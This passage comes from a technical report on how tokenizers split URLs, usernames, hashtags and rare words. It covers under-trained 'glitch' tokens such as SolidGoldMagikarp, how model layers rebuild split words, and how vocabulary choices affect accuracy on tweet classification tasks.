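| Llama 3 | https · :// · en · .wikipedia · .org · /wiki · /Sarcasm | 7 |

WordPiece or BPE may cut these pieces further but can't join them. Llama 3's minimum is lower because its rules let a full stop or slash join the word after it, so common strings such as ".org" can become tokens.

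Within these limits, the training method also affects how text is split. Yavuz and colleagues compared BPE with three other methods, using the same training text and GPT-2's pre-tokenizer for all four. BPE often keeps "https" whole in URLs. BottomUpLL, which also merges pairs but chooses the merge that most improves likelihood, may split it into http|s. This is probably because s is a very common letter, and merging strings that would often appear together by chance raises likelihood less.

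BPE does better than BottomUpLL on URLs, but BottomUpLL used slightly fewer tokens, 154 to BPE's 156, over ten sample texts that also included scientific terms, code and other languages. Yavuz and colleagues describe the samples as illustrative. The extra cut in http|s is fairly harmless, since "http" is a meaningful part of a web address.

Lower-casing a domain name does no harm, because capitals make no difference there, and it lets "Wikipedia" and "wikipedia" share a token. But the rest of a URL can be case-sensitive. Two shortened links that differ only in their capitals may lead to different pages, yet an uncased model receives identical tokens for both.

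The domain name and any random code usually take up the most tokens in a URL. A domain name has to be unique, like a handle, so many are invented words or several words run together. A random code breaks up even more because it has no familiar parts. With 26 lowercase letters, 26 uppercase letters and 10 digits to choose from, a random seven-character code has 62^7 possible values, or about 3.5 trillion.

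Storing shorter pieces of these codes doesn't help a tokenizer much. There are 62^3 = 238,328 possible three-character strings of letters and digits, more than the 200,019 tokens in gpt-oss's entire vocabulary, and covering every string one character longer would take 62 times as many tokens. Even a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens devoted entirely to random codes would average less than three characters per token. By comparison, Yavuz and colleagues' BPE tokenizer, with 128,000 tokens, averaged 4.9 bytes per token on English text. Classifiers that look for dangerous links also have to process these codes in the small pieces the tokenizer produces.

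### How often tokenizers split words in different kinds of text

Pinter and colleagues measured how often GPT-2's tokenizer splits words in six datasets. They chose it because GPT-2 had the largest vocabulary of the models they studied, so the others would probably split more. For each dataset, they also took a sample of Wikipedia with about the same number of words. The last column is the number of extra tokens per split word, plus one for the token each word would have taken unsplit.

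| Text | Share of words split | Extra tokens, compared with one per word | Average tokens per split word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (six samples) | 9% | 13–14% | 2.5 |
| News articles | 16% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Search questions and web passages | 21% | 32% | 2.6 |
| *New York Times* passages that each contain a new word | 24% | 38% | 2.6 |
| Random English tweets from 2016 | 17% | 43% | 3.5 |
| A set consisting mostly of tweets, for finding unusual names | 19% | 54% | 3.8 |
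| US tweets that contained a common emoji | 33% | 65% | 3.0 |

(The paper describes the first figure as a share of distinct words, but it must be a share of all the words in the text. The emoji tweets contain 504,644 distinct words, and GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so it can't have kept two thirds of them whole.)

The tokenizer splits about the same share of words in the random tweets as in the news articles, but a split word breaks into 3.5 pieces on average in the tweets, compared with 2.8 in the news. One would expect this if many of the split words in tweets are handles, hashtags and links, though the paper does not count these separately.

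The 33% for emoji tweets may be somewhat inflated, because Pinter and colleagues define a word as anything between two spaces. In an unprocessed tweet, that includes any attached punctuation, so "Colorado," with its comma would count as a split word even if "Colorado" were a single token.

### Why a larger vocabulary helps mainly with common strings

Adding tokens for rare words would take up a lot of space in the vocabulary and affect little of the text, because a few words are very common and an enormous number are rare. In a simple model known as Zipf's law, a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank in the list of most common words. In a text with a million distinct words, the 100 most common would then make up 36% of the text, while the 100,000 words from rank 100,001 to rank 200,000 would together make up less than 5%.

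Real tokenizers show the same diminishing returns. Google's Gemma 3 has 262,145 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-2, but Gubler found that recent tokenizers fit less than 10% more English text into each token than GPT-2 does. The gains were far larger for languages such as Hindi, which GPT-2's vocabulary has few tokens for.

Wegmann and colleagues trained BPE tokenizers with different vocabulary sizes on about 1.5 billion words from sources such as Reddit, books and news. Three of their examples show which strings benefit from a larger vocabulary.

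| Vocabulary size | "teh" (a typo) | "jumper" | "lgbtqia+" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | t · e · h | j · um · p · er | l · g · b · t · q · i · a · + |
| 4,000 | te · h | j · um · per | l · g · bt · q · ia · + |
| 32,000 | te · h | j · umper | l · g · bt · q · ia · + |
| 64,000 | teh | jumper | lg · bt · q · ia · + |
| 128,000 | teh | jumper | lgbt · q · ia · + |

The typo and the British word for a sweater are common enough to get their own tokens in a vocabulary of 64,000. "Lgbtqia+" still takes four tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000. A larger vocabulary could reduce that to two at best, because these tokenizers used GPT-2's rules, which separate the plus sign from the letters.

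The choice of training text can matter as much as size. A tokenizer that Wegmann and colleagues trained on tweets has a token for "lmao" but splits "precursor" into prec|urs|or, while one trained on Wikipedia has a token for "precursor" but splits "lmao" into l|ma|o. When the number of tokens is fixed, adding tokens for internet slang leaves fewer for other text.

Whether a moderately rare string gets its own token can also depend on which sentences happened to be in the tokenizer's training sample. Pinter and colleagues drew two samples of a million sentences from the same copy of Wikipedia and trained a Unigram tokenizer with 32,000 tokens on each. The two vocabularies differed in 8,620 tokens, or 27%. Popular hashtags also change from year to year, while the vocabulary stays the same.

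Even when a rare string gets its own token, the model may not predict it any better. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) compared models that were identical except for their vocabularies, which ranged from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The smallest vocabulary already had single tokens for nearly all of the 2,500 most common words, which make up about 74% of the text. Larger vocabularies still improved predictions overall, but almost all of the gain came from those common words.

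Predictions of the 20,000 rarest words were worse with the largest vocabulary than with the smallest. Kim measured this with the model's loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word. The average loss rose from 11.2 to 13.4, which means the probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about nine (e^2.2). Kim attributes this to a lack of data, because the model hardly ever sees the added tokens, much like the rarest entries in Sennrich and colleagues' 500,000-word list.

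These models were small, with 85 million parameters in the main experiment, and a model trained on far more text would see each rare token more often. But the effect also appeared with 450 million parameters, where the loss on the rarest words rose from 9.7 to 12.8.

There are too many URLs to give each one its own token. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a search system covering about 201 million web addresses. One token per address would require a vocabulary more than 750 times the size of Gemma 3's. If each token's embedding had 4,000 numbers, the embedding table alone would contain about 800 billion numbers. The system instead identifies each address by a pair of new tokens, each with 65,536 possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. This works because the developers have a list of the addresses in advance, and a link that isn't on the list has no pair until they add one.

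## What does a model lose, and recover, when a name arrives in pieces?

If a name is a single token, the model starts from an embedding it learned from texts containing that name. When the tokenizer splits the name, the model's layers have to combine embeddings learned mostly from other words. Generative models can do this for most words they know, even when the split is unusual. A name that never appeared in the training text is harder, because combining its pieces can't supply facts the model never learned.

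### How the layers combine the pieces

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, weighting some more than others, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model. The hidden state starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer.

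A tokenizer might split the invented handle @marlowfenn into @, mar, low, fen and n. In a generative model, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the final "n" is the first token that can represent the whole handle. It starts with the general embedding for "n", which contains nothing about this user. Attention can bring in information from the other four pieces, and the feed-forward network can combine it with the "n". In BERT, attention works in both directions, so every piece can draw on all the others.

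To see how well this works, researchers often compare hidden states by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a and b are two hidden states, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common.

### What splitting did to BERT's representations

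BERT has a token for "saturated" but splits "unsaturated" into un|##sat|##ura|##ted, because its vocabulary doesn't include ##saturated. In *Domain adaptation challenges of BERT in tokenization and sub-word representations* (2020), Nayak, Timmapathini and colleagues averaged the final hidden states of the four pieces and compared the result with "saturated". The similarity was 0.30, and it rose to 0.81 when they typed "un saturated" with a space, which kept "saturated" whole.

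Some of that rise is automatic, because the second comparison has the same token on both sides. In a better test, Nayak and colleagues took the sentence "pork has saturated fat" and replaced "saturated" with ##sat, ##ura and ##ted. The similarity between the two versions of the word was 0.57. The whole word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary included "bacon", "nutrition" and "cereal", while the pieces' nearest neighbours included "destruction", "egypt" and "malaria". But BERT doesn't normally receive a word that starts with a ## piece, so this test probably exaggerates the damage.

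Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word Representations*, ran a much larger test with BERT's normal splits. They paired English nouns and verbs, averaged BERT's hidden states for each word over ten sentences, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. They then compared the resulting ranking of pairs with the ranking from WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. The table shows the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

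| Kind of word | Neither word split | One word split | Both words split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one meaning | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Verbs with one meaning | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Nouns with several meanings | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Verbs with several meanings | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Splitting usually made the representations worse, by up to 0.10. Nouns with several meanings were an exception, and Garí Soler and colleagues found no explanation for this.

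Split words are also rarer, and rarity alone could make a representation worse. Garí Soler and colleagues therefore repeated the test with words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion words. For nouns with one meaning, the correlation still fell from 0.52 for pairs with no split words to 0.44 for pairs with two. The control was only partial, because even within this range the whole nouns were about four times as common as the nouns in pairs where both words were split.

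Where the tokenizer cut a word seemed to matter more than how many pieces it made. For pairs of split nouns with one meaning, the correlation was 0.37 when the two words had five pieces or fewer in total and 0.49 when they had more. For pairs of split nouns with several meanings, the correlation was 0.52 when the tokenizer kept the roots of both words whole and 0.38 when it cut through a root. BERT's results for nouns with one meaning did not always follow this second pattern, but most of the other comparisons did.

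BERT was also worse at telling apart different uses of a word when the word was split. Garí Soler and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from cosine similarity whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On a set with equal numbers of "same" and "different" answers, it was right 70% of the time for whole words and 57% for split words. This was partly because the classifier had learned its threshold from whole words, and split words generally have higher similarities.

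These results come from small models of 2018 to 2020. They show that splitting can blur the meaning of an ordinary word, but the main test left out proper nouns, so they do not measure the effect on names.

### How generative models rebuild words

Even in BERT, the gap between split and whole words was usually widest in the early layers and narrowed as later layers processed the context. Research on generative models has looked more closely at this recovery, which is called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to Elhage and colleagues in 2022, who found units inside a model that responded to "Libertarian", although the tokenizer had split it into Libert|arian. Other researchers found that early layers also combine the words in names such as "Beats Music".

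Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how often this recovery succeeds. They took single-token words, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as ca|ts. They gave each split word and the 100 tokens before it in the original text to Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. At each layer, they looked for the vocabulary embedding that best matched the hidden state of the last piece.

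For 93.2% of the words, the best match was the original whole word in at least one layer. This measure is generous because a match at any layer counts, but the best single layer still recovered more than 80% of the words.

A word that always takes several tokens has no embedding of its own to compare with a hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by taking the hidden state of the last piece and inserting it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model had to repeat. The model succeeded if it wrote out all the pieces from that one hidden state. It did so for 64% of the words when the hidden state came from the best layers, and for 77.4% when success from any layer counted.

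Kaplan and colleagues suggest that models have an "inner lexicon", a store of words they can recognize from the pieces, and that the missing 22.6% may not be in it. Repeating a word is also easier than understanding it, so a model could reproduce a name correctly without having learned anything about the person.

In a test of understanding that used country names, the model named the capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was a single token and 88% of the time when the name was split into two pieces. Removing the feed-forward results that matched the country's name, about 5% of the layers' contributions, lowered accuracy further, to 41%. Removing the same number at random lowered it only to 74%. Recovering a familiar name therefore depends heavily on the feed-forward networks. The drop from 95% to 88% also shows that the recovery is incomplete even for well-known names.

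In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) investigated why some splits work better than others. They split single-token words in two and measured the cosine similarity between the representations of the last piece and the unsplit word in a late layer of Llama 2 7B. The split fo|lder scored 0.94, while fo|od scored 0.51. When similarity was higher, the model's most likely next token was also more often the same as for the whole word. It matched for 78% of the splits in the top fifth by similarity and 24% in the bottom fifth.

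Busigin and Pinter then moved parts of the calculation from one word to another. For example, the split po|or works well and err|or works badly, though both end in "or". They ran the model on err|or and replaced the second layer's attention output at "or" with the output from po|or. Across 6,409 such pairs, this one change moved the hidden state 53% of the way towards that of the other word.

In pairs that share their first piece, such as fo|lder and fo|od, the same change had almost no effect, but replacing the feed-forward network's output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore passes along some information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

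All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined worked in these two steps. Most of the recovery took one to five layers in some models and five to ten in others, depending largely on how the model represents the order of tokens. Extra pieces added surprisingly few layers, because the middle pieces help pass information along. In Llama 2 7B, most of the recovery was complete by the third layer for words in two pieces and by the seventh for words in six.

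A split that looks sensible to a reader can still lead to bad predictions. When "advanced" was split as advance|d, the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the d were the start of "draft" or "diet". When it was split as ad|vanced, the predictions were almost the same as for the whole word, probably because "vanced" appears in very few words, while "d" can begin or end thousands. A handle whose last piece is a single letter or digit, as @marlowfenn's is here, may have the same problem.

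This method doesn't work directly on most handles, because it needs a whole-word version for comparison. Busigin and Pinter say it remains an open question whether models process rare words and proper names the same way.

### Tests with unusual splits of ordinary text

Researchers can also test recovery by changing the tokens of an entire prompt without changing its text. Models train almost entirely on canonical (default) tokenizations, but any other split that a model's vocabulary allows is also valid input.

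Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that chat models were very robust to such splits in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages, using six sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and reading comprehension. For each prompt, they picked splits at random from all those the vocabulary allowed, and also tried splitting everything into single characters.

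| Model | Average score with canonical tokens | Relative drop with random splits | Relative drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

These drops are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% would count as a 25% drop. The models lost a good deal of accuracy but still answered many questions correctly, even when they received the text one character at a time.

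Longer sequences explain only part of the loss. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi. In English it barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%. Splits this close in length may leave many English words intact, but Qwen3-8B also stayed near its normal English accuracy with much finer splits.

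English is probably easier because models see so much of it in training. The study did not separate the effect of training data from that of other differences between languages, such as how many tokens the vocabulary has for each.

English questions were more likely to get wrong answers if their normal tokenization was already more fragmented. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the language model could answer the question normally, each additional 0.1 tokens per word lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 10%. A post full of handles and links has many more tokens per word than a science question, so it may be more fragile too, although Ghosh and Jyothi did not test such posts.

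Larger models also seem more robust. On reading-comprehension questions, the relative drop was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion. Training on varied splits can help too.

These experiments compare the default split with a more unusual one, so they do not show how much better a model would do if a normally split name were a single token. If the default split is already close to single characters, there is little left to disrupt, and the model will look robust even if the default split hurts its performance. Ghosh and Jyothi left several languages out of their main analysis for this reason.

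### Why an unknown name is harder

The experiments mostly involve text that the models already know. A new username gives the layers much less to recover.

| Text | What the model saw in training | What its layers can recover |
|---|---|---|
| "table", split artificially into ta·ble | The word as a single token, many times | What it learned about the whole word |
| "Leiden", always split into Lei·den | The same two tokens together, many times | What it learned about the city |
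| @marlowfenn, a new handle | The pieces, mostly in unrelated words | The spelling, plus any clues from the pieces and the rest of the post |

When "table" is split into unusual pieces, the layers only have to connect them to a word the model has already learned. "Leiden" has no token of its own, but its two pieces appear together in many training sentences about the city. Nothing in training links the pieces of @marlowfenn to a particular person, so even perfect recovery would only give the model a clear representation of a string that never appeared in training.

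Models seem to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar combinations. Kaplan and colleagues made 10,000 nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier could tell the nonwords from real words with up to 89% accuracy using the hidden state of the last piece. It reached only 61% using the second-to-last piece, so the difference appears mainly once the word is complete. An invented username is probably closer to the nonwords than to the real words.

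The surrounding text therefore matters especially for a new name. If a post says "thanks @marlowfenn for the great tips", the model can infer that the handle belongs to someone who gave advice. In the BERT study, context also helped ordinary split words more than whole ones. When Garí Soler and colleagues removed the example sentences, the correlation for nouns with one meaning fell by 0.09 to 0.15 for pairs of whole words, and by 0.14 to 0.20 for pairs with at least one split word.

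A model can do some tasks without knowing who a user is. For example, a chatbot can address a reply to @marlowfenn by copying the handle's five tokens in order from its input. Describing what @marlowfenn usually posts about requires information that neither the tokens nor a better tokenizer can provide.

### Usernames with tokens of their own

A few usernames have had the opposite problem. SolidGoldMagikarp, the name of a Reddit user, was common enough in the text used to build GPT-2's tokenizer to become a single token. Several later models used the same vocabulary but rarely or never saw the name in training.

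In tests that Li and colleagues published in 2024, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote "Distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked it about "TheNitrome", part of another username, it began to describe curry. When they added a space, to make "The Nitrome", it correctly described the game developer Nitrome. The space changed the tokens, and the model did better with the name in pieces.

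People call these glitch tokens because of how models behave when given them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, prefer "under-trained tokens", which describes the cause. In models with separate input and output embeddings, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. If it never appears, the embedding stays close to its starting values, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay. The layers then receive a vector unrelated to the name. Splitting the name at least gives them pieces that the model has learned something about.

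The main cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of several models that share vocabularies.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's | 49 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
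| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from its training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

GPT-NeoX had the fewest, probably because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same text. OLMo, which has nearly the same vocabulary but different training text, had 178. SolidGoldMagikarp was a confirmed case in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

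Even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on matching text, BPE's merges can leave some tokens under-trained. BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and a shorter token stays in the vocabulary even if it rarely appears outside the longer one. "safeguar" is a step towards "safeguard", and in GPT-2's vocabulary "TheNitrome" is a step towards "TheNitromeFan". Other under-trained tokens include bytes that never occur in valid text and special markers that developers reserved for later use.

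The choice of tokens at the rare end of the vocabulary also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. One filled the last 10% with additional ordinary subwords and the other with multi-word phrases. In models with about a billion parameters, the version with phrases had far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of unused tokens. The comparison covered only embeddings, so it doesn't show how often either model would malfunction.

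### Finding under-trained tokens

Developers can look for suspicious tokens without searching the training data. The method that Land and Bartolo developed has three steps:

1. Set aside tokens that normal text can never produce and those that contain only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look.
3. Prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%, and confirm those to which it never gives a probability of 1% or more.

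For the second step, a very short input embedding is a warning sign in models with separate input and output embeddings. Models that use one table for both need a different measure. Every training step lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct answer, so the output embeddings of tokens that never appear all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference u, and calculate

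distance(i) = 1 − cos(e(i), u),

where e(i) is the output embedding of token i. A small distance means that the token looks unused.

On OLMo, whose training data is public, the method's scores closely followed the number of times each token appeared in training. Testing only the top 2% found 175 under-trained tokens, nearly as many as the 191 found by testing all 49,575 eligible tokens. In most of the models studied, confirmed under-trained tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

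*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes other methods, which look for unusual clusters of embeddings or for tokens that make a model very uncertain about what comes next. Methods based on embeddings need the model's internal numbers, which companies usually don't release for their leading chatbots.

### Do recent models still have them?

Recent open models still handle some tokens badly. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including several released in 2026. Each model had to repeat each token exactly, spell it out and count its characters.

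| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

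Tang and colleagues count every token in the last column as a glitch token, but most of these are probably not under-trained the way SolidGoldMagikarp was. A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters, because the word's embedding doesn't list them. The larger Llama model failed on fewer tokens than the smaller one, even though they share a vocabulary, so the result depends partly on the model's general ability.

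Even the tokens that a model fails to repeat are a much broader category than the one Land and Bartolo used. They confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while 11,733 tokens failed the repetition test in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. We can tell from the new figures that the problem persists, but not whether it has grown since 2024.

The evidence is thinner for closed models. Tang and colleagues cite online reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, including a bug report about GPT-6 repeating a token endlessly. An under-trained token could cause such behaviour, but so could other faults, and outsiders can't inspect the embeddings to find out.

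A model often does better when it receives a bad token's text in pieces. One model that Tang and colleagues tested has a single token for "Fortawesome" and described it as a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space, as "fort awesome", the model correctly described it as a library of icons. Across the ten models, replacing each bad token with a carefully chosen sequence of other tokens that spell the same text fixed 85% of the failures without any change to the model.

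On three of the models, undoing the last merge fixed 38% to 44% of the bad tokens, while choosing the best split for each token fixed 85% to 89%. Giving a username its own token therefore helps only if the model saw that token often enough in training to learn a useful embedding. Otherwise, a few well-trained pieces are usually a better input.

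## How much accuracy does fragmentation cost on social-media tasks?

Measured losses on social-media tasks range from nothing to almost half of a classifier's score. The largest loss comes from a hashtag experiment that changed other things besides the splitting. When the same researchers changed only the vocabulary, the loss was about 7%. Real handles and links are mostly missing from this evidence because researchers usually replace them with placeholders before testing.

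### Whole hashtags and split hashtags

In *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content*, Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models on tweets with two kinds of vocabulary, each containing 65,000 tokens. One reserved 15,000 of them for popular hashtags, stored whole with their # signs. For the other, which had no hashtag tokens, the researchers removed the # from every hashtag and let WordPiece split the rest like any other word.

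The researchers tested the models on two tasks. In the first, the model reads a tweet without its country hashtag and chooses the missing one from 16 options, including #canada and #iran. They also deleted the country's name, so the model must rely on other clues. For example, the answer is #usa for a 2017 tweet about fans rushing to buy Chiefs gear after the team won its division. In the second task, OffensEval 2019, the model decides whether a tweet is offensive.

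Both tasks use F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test set contains 60 offensive tweets, and a classifier flags 50 tweets, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/50, or 0.6, its recall is 30/60, or 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.55. With several classes, micro-F1 pools the answers for all of them, so common classes count most. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

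| Task and measure | Popular hashtags kept whole | All hashtags split, without the # |
|---|---|---|
| Country hashtag, micro-F1 | 0.561 | 0.314 |
| Country hashtag, macro-F1 | 0.493 | 0.156 |
| Offensive tweets, F1 | 0.491 | 0.506 |
| Offensive tweets, AUC | 0.567 | 0.636 |

On the country task, the model with split hashtags scored 44% lower than the other model in micro-F1 and 68% lower in macro-F1. It probably did worst on the less common countries.

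Amba Hombaiah and colleagues explain the difference with #ItsComingHome, a slogan about winning the football World Cup. WordPiece splits it into "Its", "Coming" and "Home". None of these words has anything to do with football, though the split is good by most standards because all three are ordinary words. A model with a token for the whole hashtag can learn directly what kind of tweet it appears in, while a model that receives three words can also learn what they mean together but has to distinguish the slogan from sentences about somebody coming home.

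The # sign would help with that, but the split version had lost it, so "#amazon" and "amazon" became identical input. The other model could still tell popular hashtags from ordinary words. Some of the gap between 0.314 and 0.561 may therefore come from removing the sign. A third version that split the hashtags but kept the # would have shown how much, but the researchers did not train one.

Length may also have contributed. The researchers limited each tweet to 32 tokens, and splitting hashtags adds tokens, so the limit may have cut off the end of some tweets. Fragmentation would have caused that loss, but a higher limit would prevent it.

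Keeping hashtags whole did not help models classify offensive tweets. F1 fell from 0.506 to 0.491, a drop about the size of the reported margins of error. AUC fell more clearly. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen offensive tweet above a randomly chosen inoffensive one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and both models were weak by this measure. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues point out that few tweets in this set have hashtags, and that most of those hashtags don't reveal whether the tweet is offensive. The 15,000 hashtag tokens also took up vocabulary space that the other model used for ordinary subwords, which could explain why the score fell.

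### When splitting helps

Splitting can improve accuracy if the alternative is a word the model doesn't know. In *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019), Bodapati, Gella and colleagues gave simple classifiers the output of BERT's tokenizer instead of whole words. On personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, this raised F1 from 93.3 to 94.5 (out of 100) for one classifier and from 92.8 to 94.1 for another. On toxic comments, the gains were about half a point. Results on a small set of hateful tweets were mixed.

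Abusive comments contain many misspellings, missing spaces and disguised words such as "w0m3n". Subwords let a classifier recognize familiar parts of this text. BERT's tokenizer also separates punctuation from words and lowercases the text, which may account for some of the gain.

The quality of the pieces matters, though. When Bodapati and colleagues trained a BPE vocabulary on the comments, the first classifier's score on personal attacks fell to 81.5. They used about as many merges as BERT's vocabulary but far less text.

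### Vocabularies that go out of date

A hashtag can have its own token only if it was already popular when developers built the vocabulary. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues measured how quickly popularity changes by listing the 40,000 most common words, WordPiece tokens and hashtags on Twitter in each year from 2013 to 2019. They compared the lists with the formula

shift = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where |A ∩ B| is the number of items on both lists and |A ∪ B| is the number on at least one. The shift is larger than the share of items replaced, because the bottom of the fraction counts both the items that dropped out and those that took their places. The last column converts the first year's figures into the share replaced.

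| Most common 40,000 | Shift, 2013 to 2014 | Shift, 2013 to 2019 | Share of the list replaced by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 18.31% | 37.49% | 10% |
| WordPiece tokens | 19.63% | 38.47% | 11% |
| Hashtags | 58.75% | 78.31% | 42% |

Hashtags changed more in one year than words did in six. Even so, the 2013 WordPiece vocabulary could represent all but 0.54% of the 2014 text. Most new strings break into pieces, such as gr|ie|zman|n for the footballer Griezmann.

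To measure the loss in accuracy, the researchers trained a model on tweets from 2017 with the vocabulary from 2013. Its micro-F1 on the country task was 6.57% lower than with a vocabulary from 2017. If the baseline was the 0.561 reported for their standard 2017 model, the score fell to about 0.52. This is better evidence about tokenization than the whole-hashtag test, because both models were trained on tweets from the same year.

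Old training text lowered the score much more. A model trained on 2016 tweets, with a 2016 vocabulary, scored 0.418 on the 2017 task, a loss of 25%. Its vocabulary was only one year old, so most of the loss probably came from text missing from its training data.

The 2014 results show an even larger gap but are less reliable. The 2013 model scored 0.124 in micro-F1 and 0.014 in macro-F1, against 0.467 and 0.357 for the 2014 model. A classifier that predicted the same country for every tweet would get almost exactly the 2013 model's scores if that country accounted for 12.4% of the tweets. The 2013 model may therefore have failed to learn the task at all, in which case the gap would be a poor measure of how quickly a vocabulary ages.

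Amba Hombaiah and colleagues propose updating the vocabulary without changing its size:

1. Watch how well the model predicts hidden tokens in new tweets, and start an update when it gets clearly worse.
2. Run WordPiece training on recent tweets to get a new list of tokens, ranked by frequency.
3. Keep every old token that is also on the new list, and drop the rest.
4. Fill the empty places with the most frequent new tokens. If the vocabulary includes whole hashtags, update those in the same way.
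5. Keep the learned embeddings of the surviving tokens, give the new ones random embeddings, and continue training on recent tweets.

The last step is essential, because a new token with a random embedding is as useless as SolidGoldMagikarp was. The researchers got the best results by choosing tweets that contained new tokens or tokens whose meaning seemed to be changing. A model updated this way scored 0.670 on the 2017 task, against 0.656 with randomly chosen tweets and 0.561 for the model trained only on 2017 tweets. Updating a model took 77% fewer training steps than training a new one.

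It isn't clear how much the new vocabulary contributed to these gains, because the updated models had also seen more tweets: 69 million in total, compared with 45 million for the model trained only on 2017 tweets. The researchers also did not test an updated model that kept its old vocabulary.

Even a hashtag with its own token can become outdated, because its meaning changes. By 2017, about half of the 1,000 words that most often appeared with #usa in 2014 had dropped off the list. Many of the 2014 tweets were about the World Cup, while many from 2017 were about US politics. The tokenizer treats the hashtag the same way in both years, so the model can learn the difference only from new training text.

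### Models built for Twitter

Several groups have trained encoders on tweets, and some also built a tokenizer from tweets. In *Bernice*, DeLucia, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder of the same name on 2.5 billion tweets in 66 languages and built its 250,000-token Unigram tokenizer from tweets. XLM-R, a multilingual model, has a tokenizer of about the same size built from general web pages.

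DeLucia and colleagues compared the two tokenizers on 6,125 trending hashtags that they collected after Bernice's training data ended. Bernice's tokenizer averaged 5.0 tokens per hashtag and XLM-R's averaged 6.5. The difference was proportionally much smaller for whole tweets, which averaged 26.3 tokens with Bernice's tokenizer and 27.9 with XLM-R's.

| Hashtag | Bernice's tokenizer | XLM-R's tokenizer |
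|---|---|---|
| #DahmerNetflix | D · ah · mer · Netflix | D · ah · mer · Net · flix |
| #NoGOPAbortionBans | No · GOP · Abortion · Ban · s | No · G · OPA · bor · tion · Ban · s |
| #pakvsengland | pak · vs · england | pak · v · seng · land |

The table leaves out the # sign. The tweet-based tokenizer's vocabulary includes words that are common on Twitter, such as "GOP" and "Netflix". XLM-R's tokenizer joins the end of "GOP" to the start of "Abortion", and the "s" of "vs" to the start of "england". But both tokenizers break the surname "Dahmer" into the same three pieces, so training on tweets doesn't necessarily help with a name that only recently became popular.

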